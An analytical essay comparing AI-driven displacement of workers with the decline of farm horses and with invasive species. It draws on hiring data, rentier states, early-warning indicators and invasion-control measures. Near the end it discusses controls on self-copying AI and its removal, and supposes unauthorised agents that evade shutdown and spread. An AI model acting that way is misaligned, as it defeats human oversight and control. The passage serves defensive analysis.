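In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of human labour in production would shrink and then end, as that of horses had. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even though railways and the telegraph took over some of their work. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* puts the number on farms in 1910 at more than 24 million, or three or four for the average farm. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts the peak at 26.7 million, in 1918. The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of pulling power with counts of animals. The 1910 count comes from *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, those for 1920 to 1950 from Csorba's US Department of Agriculture report *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), and the 1960 count from Olmstead and Rhode.

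| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 million | close to 0 |
| 1920 | 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

Breeding declined long before most of the horses disappeared. Breeders compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio of price to cost reduced the share of colts in the herd by about 7 to 9%. In six important breeding states, the number of registered studs typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. Yet the number of animals old enough to work kept rising until 1923.

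By 1931 breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the herd. At that rate the herd would eventually have shrunk by half even if tractors had never improved again. But breeding picked up for a while in the 1930s, when the Depression slowed the spread of tractors.

Farmers mostly let their horses grow old. The average age of horses and mules rose from about nine years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, though this share reached nearly half in the 1950s. Olmstead and Rhode think that farmers' affection for their horses slowed the change. Csorba reports that in 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year, so many farmers were keeping horses they hardly used.

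For most of the period, this probably wasn't a large committed loss, though it looks like one. Early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing corn. A model that could do both went on sale in 1924, and tractors became better at hauling after manufacturers began fitting rubber tyres in 1932. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that farmers kept both horses and tractors mainly because tractors could not yet do every job, and that most farms needed horses until the early 1940s.

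Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which farmers switch to tractors as soon as it pays. The model has no habits, credit limits or other obstacles, yet it closely reproduces the slow spread of tractors. Tractors kept getting better, and farm wages doubled in the 1940s, which made horses more expensive to use because they required more labour. If tractors and wages had stayed as they were in 1920, many more horses would have remained in use. The case for a committed loss is stronger for the early 1940s, when farms still had about 13 million horses and mules but most farms no longer needed them.

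Slow adoption of AI would be weak evidence that people are already bound to lose their position. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to spread from 10% to 90% of their eventual users. Some firms may also delay adoption to wait for a better product.

Falling prices also helped horses survive. By 1925 a grown horse cost less than half as much as in 1915, after inflation. Feed became cheaper too, partly because tractors freed land that had grown it, so for a time the tractor made its competitor cheaper. Wages can fall in the same way, but people can't live on less than subsistence.

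### What horses could not do

Tabarrok argues that people are safer than horses were because engines were better than horses at everything by roughly the same factor, whereas AI's advantage over people varies from task to task. The history of the tractor contradicts the claim about engines. For decades, tractors were good at some farm jobs and useless at others, which horses kept doing until engineers built tractors that did them well.

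His point that people can use new technology is stronger, since a farmer can drive a tractor and a horse cannot. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had replaced at least 1.7 million farm workers, or about 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Those workers could look for jobs in factories and offices, while displaced horses had no comparable work to move to. People keep this advantage only while there is other work they do better or more cheaply than AI.

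Breeders also decided how many horses there would be. An employer who stops hiring claims handlers reduces their number but does not decide how many children people have. The horse's decline is therefore a much better guide to what could happen to an occupation than to what could happen to humanity.

The best-known objection to Leontief's comparison is the political one made by Brynjolfsson and McAfee in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015): people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Their example is Alaska, where voters approved a constitutional amendment by two to one to create a fund from the state's oil revenue. In 2014 the fund paid each eligible resident $1,884, which is only about $5 a day. A similar dividend from AI could replace some lost wages.

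Ownership would protect few people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society has generally owned little more than 5% of its wealth, and an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. Most people would have to rely on their votes, or on the threat of revolt, to get a share of what others own. The political part of the objection holds only if they keep that influence after their work has lost its value.

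### Governments with other sources of money

Rentier states, whose governments live on oil or other outside income, offer a partial test of this, but researchers disagree about the result. In a review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, find that dependence on oil and minerals neither undermines democracy nor makes transitions to democracy less complete.

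The disagreement is partly about method. Many earlier studies compared countries with one another, which can mislead. If a few powerful families have blocked both elections and new industries in a country for a century, and oil is then found there, the country will depend on it heavily because it has little else to sell. Oil dependence and dictatorship will then occur together, although the families caused both. Haber and Menaldo instead compare each country with its own past. In the published version of *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they add that the earlier studies covered relatively short periods.

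Comparing a country with its own past is also the better way to look for a committed loss, because it can show what happens to the same population after its government finds another source of money. But a study that finds no loss of democracy cannot rule out a loss too slow to appear in its data.

Ross's finding about durable regimes concerns dictators who stay in power, not democracies that fall. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that have done well. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so its citizens already had the means to control how the government used the money. This suggests that established democratic institutions can survive a large new source of revenue, and that people under a dictatorship have more to fear from such revenue.

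But Norway still taxes wages and, like other oil states, still needs human workers and soldiers, so these studies cannot show whether the vote would give people's position lasting support or only delay its loss.

### Visible crises and slow erosion

Voters who still have influence also have to notice the problem in time. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that they and their governments will not. The argument has four steps:

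1. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention favour sudden, emotional events over slow problems.
2. Governments move money and staff to whatever crisis is most visible.
3. Experts in prevention leave or spend their time on emergencies, so governments become less able to question what AI recommends.
4. Governments then delegate more decisions to AI, which weakens their own ability further.

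Elections and budgets continue throughout, but people decide less and less. Sahoo describes the human ability to challenge and change AI's recommendations with this equation:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α)

- C is that ability, and t is the year.
- D is the share of decisions that governments delegate to AI.
- δ is the yearly loss from full delegation, which Sahoo sets at 8%.
- α is the yearly loss from lack of practice, set at 9%. It applies only in years when people do not use the ability.

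With full delegation and no practice, the ability falls by 17% a year, which leaves about 6% after 15 years. Sahoo's simulation reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years with lower rates of loss and 8 to 12 years with higher rates.

These dates depend on an assumption that Sahoo does not test, which is that ability can fall but never rise. The equation includes no training, hiring or relearning, so any constant level of delegation, however small, eventually reduces ability to nothing. Tilman's model of habitat loss, by contrast, lets new plants replace some of the dead ones. Sahoo's equation cannot represent a government that keeps its ability steady by training enough new auditors each year.

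Sahoo's historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo compares US federal spending on prevention and on emergencies, and reports that prevention spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation. Sahoo says prevention's share of all federal spending fell from 86% to 52%, which is impossible, because $150 billion was only about a twentieth of federal spending in 2007. The percentages may refer to the two categories combined. Even if the fall is real, the result depends heavily on which programmes count as prevention, and AI did not cause it.

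A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. An insurer that dismisses 5,000 people is likely to make the news, while one that leaves 5,000 posts unfilled over ten years may not. But officials sometimes notice slow declines. In the mid-1920s, when farms still had around 20 million horses and mules, the US Department of Agriculture published articles with titles such as "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight". It could foresee the shortage because it counted young animals separately. The warning did not stop the decline, since farmers were happy to buy tractors instead.

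Sahoo's scenario starts after AI can allocate public resources better and faster than people, so it is mostly a forecast about future AI. It would describe a committed loss only where governments have already delegated so much to today's systems that their remaining experts will retire without successors.

### A debt that has nothing to do with AI

The case that people are already committed to a loss is weakest when the loss is extinction. If AI stopped improving now, it would still need people to mine metals, make chips and repair power stations to keep it running. In Lo and Zhao's model, that degree of dependence protects people from extinction.

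Henry Gee, a palaeontologist and an editor at *Nature*, thinks humanity may already carry an extinction debt for other reasons. In Scientific American's *Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct*, Gee argues that people have degraded their habitat and take 25 to 40% of the organic matter that plants produce. Humans also have less genetic variation than a few troupes of wild chimpanzees. Sperm quality has fallen, perhaps because of pollution or the stress of crowded cities, and families have become smaller. Gee adds that extinction debt most threatens species that dominate their habitat, as humans do.

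This last point misapplies the theory. In Tilman's model the dominant species goes extinct first because it spreads poorly, but humans have spread to almost every part of the world. Gee also misstates the decline in fertility. In most countries, the number of children per woman has fallen below the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the parents, but Gee writes that births in most countries are now well below deaths. The world still has far more births than deaths.

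Two of Gee's causes would weaken as the population fell, because fewer people would mean less crowding and more land and food for each person. These causes could shrink the population, but they give no reason to expect it to fall to zero.

Gee's estimates of when humans will go extinct vary widely. In RNZ's *Why Homo sapiens are doomed to go extinct* (2021), he suggested a few hundred to 1,000 years. In his later book, *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire*, he allows up to 10,000 years. Publishers Weekly called the book's warning unpersuasive.

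Low birth rates alone could produce the shorter estimate. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and the population would fall from eight billion to one million in about 27 generations, or 800 years. But birth rates would have to stay that low in every part of the population throughout. If one small group kept having more than 2.1 children per woman, it would make up a growing share of humanity, and the total would eventually rise again.

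## Early indicators that carry over

Ecologists often judge a population's future by counting its young, because adults can live for years in a place where they no longer replace themselves, as red squirrels did among dense populations of greys. Several other ecological indicators also have human counterparts, but they differ greatly in how early they would show a loss and how often they give false alarms.

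### Failed recruitment

A fall in recruitment is an early warning of decline because each year's recruits are a small part of the population. Suppose a profession has 40,000 members who each work for 40 years, so it needs 1,000 recruits a year. If it recruits only 500 a year, it shrinks by 1.25% in the first year, by about 6% in five years and by half in 40 years. But the number of members in their first four years of work halves within four years. Someone who counted only the total could easily miss the change for a decade.

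Downey and Richardson describe American woods invaded by honeysuckle, where three native herbs survived as well as they did elsewhere but produced fewer seeds. In South Africa, many native plants had fewer seeds left in the soil where an acacia had invaded. Neither finding proves that the plants will die out, because most seeds never become adults anyway.

Falling recruitment can be a false alarm for people too. Employers hire less in a recession but may catch up afterwards, and some people enter a profession in middle age. A profession can also shrink without an earlier fall in recruitment if employers suddenly dismiss their experienced staff.

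### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on hiring since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month in a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

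| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |

If young workers' employment in exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level. It is at 89%, which is 19% lower. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

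The gap came from a fall in hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as did those in other occupations. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI played a part, because most rival explanations do not predict it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They test several other explanations on a related measure, the difference of about 18 percentage points in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed groups.

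- **Interest rates** rose shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to them leaves the gap at 18 points. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics from February 2026, the same economists accept that rates affect employment overall but not that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.
- **Remote work** may make firms less willing to train beginners. Adjusting for it reduces the gap to 15 points. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounts for much more of the pattern.
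- **Education** matters most. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, and in a second sample the gap falls to 6 points and could be due to chance. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.
- **The pandemic** gave exposed occupations a temporary boost. Their relative position rose by 13 points up to mid-2020 and then fell by 30. The first 13 points of the fall only undid the boost, but the other 17 took these occupations below their position in 2018 and 2019.

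The payroll firms may not be typical, which is a larger doubt. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in these firms but only about 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a national household survey. ADP's clients include few very small firms, so young people may have found work in businesses that the payroll data miss.

French data show a similar pattern. Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France summary by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Fewer contracts have ended too. Total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

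A survey can miss this kind of loss. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion. The question was about jobs people had lost, so it could not detect jobs that employers never advertised, just as checking whether adult squirrels are still alive would not detect a shortage of young ones.

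Employers have probably cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI, but AI could be responsible for much or little of that cutback. The 19% overstates the loss of income, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of it. Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only about 2%.

### Six thresholds of decline

Failed recruitment can begin a long decline, which Downey and Richardson divide into six thresholds. The table adds a human counterpart for each.

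| Threshold | A plant species | An occupation such as translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A population loses more plants than it gains | More translators leave the trade than enter it |
| 2 | A population has no living plants, but seeds or dormant roots remain | A city has no working translators, but former ones still live there |
| 3 | That population's seeds are gone too, though other populations survive | Nobody in that city can translate |
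| 4 | No plants are growing anywhere, but some seeds remain in the soil | Nobody works as a translator, but some people still could |
| 5 | The species survives only in cultivation or storage | The skill survives only in hobbyists and textbooks |
| 6 | Nothing is left | Nobody can translate or learn how |

The third threshold matters most for reversing a local loss. Before a population crosses it, clearing the invader may be enough because the remaining seeds can grow, but afterwards seeds have to come from elsewhere. Downey and Richardson warn that even long-lived seeds dwindle quickly once plants stop adding new ones, so a species that has vanished above ground from a long-invaded site will usually soon disappear from the soil too.

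The number of people who could still do a job may therefore matter more than the number who are doing it. Seeds can survive for several human lifetimes, but a former translator's skills fade without practice and are lost when the translator dies. If a trade closed completely, a city could move from the second threshold to the third within a generation. Unlike plants, however, people can relearn a trade from books or from someone in another city.

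By this standard, the exposed occupations in the payroll data have not crossed even the first threshold as a group, since their total employment rose by 4%. That figure is somewhat inflated because Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed only firms that survived, which tend to grow faster than average. Some individual occupations may well have crossed the first threshold.

Averages can also obscure losses among the most vulnerable. Downey and Richardson describe an Australian study of the invasive shrub *Lantana camara*, in which fern species began to disappear once the shrub covered 30% of the ground. Herbs and vines persisted until cover was much higher, though still below 80%, and trees and shrubs showed no threshold. The most sensitive species may be gone before anyone starts a study. Freelancers might likewise lose work before anyone studies the effect, since employers can stop using them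 without dismissing anyone and payroll records do not include them.

### Range and growth when rare

A single invader can eliminate a plant species only if it reaches every place where the species grows. Downey and Richardson consider this unlikely for a widespread native, at least in the short term, but note that several invaders may together cover its range. In one study they cite, 43% of the native plants threatened by invasive plants faced more than one invader.

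For people, the equivalent of a species' range is the set of occupations, regions and kinds of decision in which AI has not displaced them. A chatbot, a driverless lorry and a warehouse robot each threaten only part of that range, so a study of any one product would understate the combined loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide a rough measure. Employment of young workers rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations and about 30% of the most exposed, so young people could still find work even in some of the most exposed occupations. If their range were shrinking, both percentages would fall over time.

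A refuge is useful only if people can maintain their numbers there. Their growth rate when rare would show this more directly, and the best places to measure it are firms and offices where AI already does most of the work. If employers there start hiring people again, or if the number of people employed levels off, people will probably keep a smaller place alongside AI. If the last few posts keep disappearing, the process looks more like exclusion.

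This growth rate is easier to measure for workers than for prairie plants. Suppose that in firms where people are rare, 10% of the workers leave each year and about as many arrive, all independently of one another. A sample of 8,000 workers would then be enough to estimate the growth rate to within about one percentage point, and payroll records cover millions of people. Finding a fair comparison is harder, because firms that automate heavily may have been shrinking or expanding already. The French finding on firms that use AI intensively does not resolve the question either, because people are not necessarily rare in those firms.

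Pay could be another indicator, since people who become scarce but are still needed should earn more. In the payroll data, starting pay for young workers shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI, which is consistent with either a weak effect or wages that adjust slowly.

### Critical slowing down

Some indicators can be used without knowing what threatens a population. They rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point. A healthy fish population might return to normal within two years of a bad winter, while one near collapse might take ten.

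In the simplest model, a population is pushed away from its usual level by random disturbances and returns at a rate λ per time step. Two statistics then depend on λ:

correlation between successive observations = e^(−λ)

variance = σ²/(2λ)

where σ measures the size of the disturbances. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.90, because each observation now retains more of the previous one. The variance rises fivefold, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. An observer could therefore detect the slowdown from a long record of counts.

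Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, kept populations of water fleas in the laboratory and gradually worsened the conditions for some of them. Four indicators gave evidence of the approaching tipping point as early as 110 days, about eight generations, before the populations reached it. Comparison with populations in constant conditions proved important because the early fluctuations of a new population can obscure the signal.

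Historical records seldom offer such a standard. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations whose conditions never changed, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. When they examined only these, many showed rising variance and correlation beforehand. A population that collapses by chance must first go through a run of bad luck, which looks like slow recovery.

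The fallacy in the title is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the chance that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. A historian of vanished trades could make a similar mistake if she found that hiring became erratic before each trade disappeared and concluded that erratic hiring signals disappearance. She would also have to check the trades that survived, many of which may also have had erratic hiring.

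O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) included cases without a collapse in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They studied drifting algae and tiny animals in nine lakes, for a total of 18 cases, and found signs of a true tipping point in only four. The best type of early-warning method correctly classified 59% of monthly records and 71% of yearly ones, neither clearly better than chance.

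A machine-learning model flagged 92% of the monthly records that were heading for a tipping point, but also 80% of those that were not. The study had 44 records of the first kind and 242 of the second, so these rates imply about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model could still be useful if missing a collapse were much worse than intervening needlessly.

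*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar result for ten honeybee hives in northern Italy. Five had a heavy infestation of parasitic mites and collapsed, while five received treatment and survived. The table gives the chance that each indicator would rank a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

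| Indicator | Daily average temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising correlation | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

Tracking the fall in temperature worked better than either measure of slowing down, although ten hives are too few to rule out luck. Temperature was also a poor guide to the number of bees, since some hives stayed warm while their colonies shrank. In simulations, detecting slowing down reliably took more than four years, even with frequent measurements.

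In the bee models, a colony's size declines steadily to zero as conditions worsen, as does the native population in the Lotka-Volterra example when the newcomers' carrying capacity rises. In such cases, a falling population count is itself a warning, and an indirect statistic may add little.

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) found that some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, and that some slow down without any abrupt shift. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports that there is no such slowdown before a sudden shock, or when conditions change faster than the system can adapt. Rapid progress in AI could easily create either condition for an occupation.

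The data series are also too short to show a trend in variance or correlation. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate, and finding a trend takes several estimates. The 43 months from ChatGPT's release to June 2026 provide enough monthly figures for about one. Larger economic shocks could also produce the same signal. If shocks became 2.24 times as large, the variance of employment would rise fivefold even if employment recovered as fast as before.

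Recovery is easier to measure after a deliberate disturbance, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest where feasible. An organisation could switch off its AI systems for a day and time how long its staff took to restore normal service. If that time rose from two hours to ten over a few years, the recovery rate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 per hour, and the fall would be clear without a long statistical record.

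### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is a slow indicator because it covers the whole economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, the missing jobs would amount to about 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or 1% of the total. If those workers earned average pay and output stayed the same, labour's share would fall from 60% to about 59.4%, a change small enough that an ordinary fluctuation could hide it.

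A larger fall in labor's share of income would still be ambiguous, because wages may be rising anyway and the share also falls when firms with few competitors raise their profits. It would also be a late warning, since in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, many cognitive workers are already unemployed by the time the share has fallen sharply. A stable share would be good evidence that workers as a whole are not losing income to the owners of capital, but it would not rule out a severe loss for one occupation or age group.

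### Ceding judgment to AI

People can keep their jobs and salaries while losing influence over the decisions they sign off on. There is less evidence on this than on employment. In a 2026 survey, 299 employees of UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools answered four questions about what the researcher called cognitive dependency, covering confidence in AI output after only a brief review, deference to it and difficulty working without it. People who used AI every day reported the strongest signs of dependency.

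Employees answered the survey only once, and the results rely on what they said about themselves. Frequent use may make people dependent on AI, or people who find a task difficult may use AI more. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a "brief" review, and a brief review is sensible for some tasks.

*Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort what users believed, valued or did, but the proportion grew over time. Conversations are better evidence than people's opinions about their own habits, but researchers can seldom tell from them what a user did afterwards or whether that person could have decided well alone.

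How often reviewers overrule AI is an obvious measure, but it is easy to misread. If the officials in a benefits office reject 10% of an AI system's recommendations one year and 2% a few years later, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. The office could find out by planting 100 known errors in the recommendations each year. Officials who still catch 90 have kept their judgment, but if the number falls from 90 to 40, they have lost influence even though they still sign every decision.

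### Which indicators come early enough

The table ranks the indicators by how likely they are to reveal a loss while people can still reverse it without much difficulty. The last column gives a reading that would be evidence against displacement.

| Rank | Indicator | When it would reveal a loss | Reading against displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recruitment | Often years before total employment falls | Hiring in exposed work recovers while AI use there keeps growing |
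| 2 | Performance without AI | While some people can still retrain the others | Staff catch as many planted errors and recover from outages as quickly as before |
| 3 | Growth where people are rare | After some workplaces have automated, but before most have | Human numbers there level off or rise |
| 4 | Range | While the loss is spreading | People enter new kinds of work as fast as they leave old ones |
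| 5 | Labour's share and total employment | After a large loss of income | Both remain stable as AI use grows |
| 6 | Critical slowing down in statistical records | Unpredictably, or never | None, because the signal is often absent before a real collapse |

Recruitment ranks first because monthly data already exist and because experienced workers are still there to train newcomers when recruitment starts to fall. Growth where people are rare better distinguishes coexistence from exclusion. It ranks lower only because nobody can measure it until AI has taken over most of the work somewhere.

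None of these indicators measures whether people can survive. The nearest equivalent of a falling resource level would be people having to work more hours or spend a larger share of their income to pay for food, housing and energy, especially in places with many data centres. Birth rates are a poor indicator because they fell below replacement in many countries long before modern AI. Rana and Singh's five properties address a separate question, whether AI systems can multiply without permission.

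Forecasters should choose in advance which figures they will judge their forecasts by. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes updated figures from the payroll data, so anyone can check a forecast against them. Someone who thinks AI caused the 19% gap should expect it to widen as firms use more AI, and to widen most in occupations where AI does tasks instead of helping people do them. If the gap closed over the next few years despite growing use of AI, a temporary slump in hiring would be the better explanation.

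## Interventions that carry over

How much people could do about a falling indicator depends on how far displacement has gone. Ecologists have a series of measures against invasive species, which usually cost more and fail more often as an invader spreads. The table pairs each measure with the closest proposal for AI.

| Stage | Ecological measure | Closest proposal for AI | What it would mainly protect |
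|---|---|---|---|
| Before arrival | Screening | Limits on AI that can copy itself, and records of each lineage | Survival |
| First small populations | Detection and rapid removal | Shutting down unauthorised copies | Survival |
| Spread | Containment | Slower deployment | Income during the transition |
| Established invader | Biological control | AI that monitors other AI | Survival and influence |
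| Established invader | Reserves | Roles, decisions and cultural work kept for people | Influence and some income |
| Natives in decline | Restoring habitat | Broad ownership or dividends | Income, and through it survival |

A measure from ecology carries over well if it works by the same mechanism in both settings, if the people who would use it are still able to when the warning comes, and if it survives competition between firms and between states.

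### Screening before entry

Before anyone can import a new plant species into Australia, officials answer 49 questions about its biology, its undesirable traits and where else it grows. They accept a species that scores below 1, reject one that scores above 6 and investigate the rest. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an economic analysis in which this system paid for itself within a decade and would save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years.

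Screening produces many false alarms because few species become invasive. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed plants would become invasive, and screening flags 90% of them but also 10% of the harmless ones. Officials would then turn away 18 invaders and 98 harmless plants. Those false alarms are acceptable if an invader costs millions and a gardener can easily choose another shrub. They are harder to justify for AI if a rejected system could have led to useful medical discoveries.

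Prevention still gets little money. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) adds up the most reliable cost records since 1960. The totals are $2.8 billion of spending before invasions, $72.7 billion after them, and $1,131 billion of damage. On average, spending on a species began 11 years after the first report of damage. Cuthbert and colleagues estimate that such delays have cost the world about $1.2 trillion. This figure comes from a curve fitted to global totals and is larger than all the damage in their records. It implies that immediate action would have prevented nearly all the damage, which is hard to believe given how often campaigns fail.

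For AI, Müller and his co-authors want to screen for the ability to reproduce. They recommend central human control over the reproduction of AI, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh propose rules that an auditor could check:

- Developers keep lineage records of an agent's instructions, memory, tools, reward models and changes to its trained weights.
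- No agent obtains cloud computing by itself or deploys itself without supervision.
- Every variant carries a digital signature that somebody can revoke.
- Before release, the agent passes shutdown tests that the developer specified in advance, including tests in unfamiliar conditions.

The mechanism is the same as at the Australian border, since a population that cannot reproduce cannot spread by itself. Lineage records would also give officials a history of how a new AI system's close relatives behaved elsewhere, which they already have for plants. The records might help people tell which AI deserves their help, and Lo and Zhao's insurance argument depends on that skill. But the rules would do little for people's incomes, since authorised copies can replace people too.

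Screening happens before any damage, while people can still act. Müller and colleagues compare the present to the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how new animal diseases could reach people and governments could have regulated those routes more strictly.

Competition is a smaller problem here than for most other measures, because a firm gains little from agents that escape its control. A firm may still be tempted to let agents rent computing power without case-by-case approval, which takes staff time. States face a harder problem, because a model released in one country can be downloaded in every other. *One Biosecurity is essential to implement One Health* (Hulme, Dechoum and colleagues, 2025) points out that biosecurity rests on international law, including a World Trade Organization agreement on health measures and conventions on plant protection and ships' ballast water.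 These treaties show that trading rivals can agree on common rules against biological threats. However, copied model files are harder for inspectors to find than pests in shipping containers.

### Early detection and rapid removal

California's agriculture department tries to eradicate certain weeds wherever they appear. In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations of 18 of these species from 1972 to 2000. They counted a weed as eradicated when nobody had found a plant on the site for three straight years.

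| Infested area | Infestations | Eradicated | Average work per successful eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 15 | 13 | 63 hours |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 7 | 3 | 180 hours |
| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 14 | 5 | 1,496 hours |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 13 | 3 | 1,845 hours |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 4 | 0 | – |

At an estimated $96 per hour of work, a success cost about $6,000 in the smallest size group and $177,000 in the largest group that had any. The four infestations of more than 1,000 hectares had averaged 42,751 hours of work, or about $4.1 million, and the weeds were still there. Some of the unfinished campaigns may have succeeded later. The three successes above 100 hectares were easier than their size suggests, because the weeds were so sparse that workers had to treat less than one hectare in each case.

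Responding quickly to an invasion seems to matter mainly because it keeps the infested area small. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012), from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), summarises an analysis of 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Only the extent of the infestation predicted success; reaction time, knowledge of the species and whether the campaign was on an island did not. Ten years may be soon enough to act against a slow-growing shrub, but software that copies itself could spread widely in a day.

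Eradication success rates depend heavily on what people are trying to remove. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of 1,550 documented eradications succeeded, but many of these involved vertebrates on islands, and people may be more likely to document a success than a failure. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* (Howell, 2012) reports only four successes among 111 weed programmes, though most of the 111 were still under way. All four successes covered less than a hectare, and many other programmes of that size had not succeeded. Misjudging how far the weed had spread seems to have been a major problem in the 21 programmes that the government abandoned.

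Shutting down every running copy of an unauthorised AI system would not be enough to eradicate it, because it can return from a file on a forgotten disk. In this respect it would be more like a weed, which can regrow from seeds in the soil, than like goats on an island, which hunters can eradicate by shooting the last one.

Removing some but not all of the agents could still stop an outbreak. In Crawley and Tanaka's model of cooperating agents, attempts to add agents have to succeed 20% of the time to make up for losses, and the population becomes self-sustaining at about 463 agents. If faster shutdowns raised that break-even rate to 25%, the threshold would be about 2,900 by the same formula. The demand for "absolute" control may therefore be stricter than necessary in the short term, but over a longer period, the agents that evade shutdown would leave the most copies.

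Another weakness of rapid removal is that a small population seldom looks dangerous. Veitch and Clout describe how animal-welfare campaigners stopped the eradication of a new grey squirrel population in Italy, and expect later control to kill many more squirrels than eradication would have. People who enjoy using an AI agent may likewise object to its removal while there are only a few copies. But firms and states should have little reason to protect a copy that none of them controls, so they can still use rapid removal while competing if they share information about outbreaks.

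### Containment and a two-week head start

When removal fails, managers can try to slow or reverse the invader's spread. Rejmánek and Pitcairn describe a 45-year campaign against the parasitic weed *Striga asiatica* in North and South Carolina. The campaign cost more than $250 million and reduced the infested area from 20,000 square kilometres to 28.

*The value of looking ahead* compares two ways of containing the mountain pine beetle in North America. Managers who planned for where the beetle would go slowed its spread more in the long term than those who reacted to where it already was. But they might not see any benefit at first, which makes this planning hard to defend in a yearly budget.

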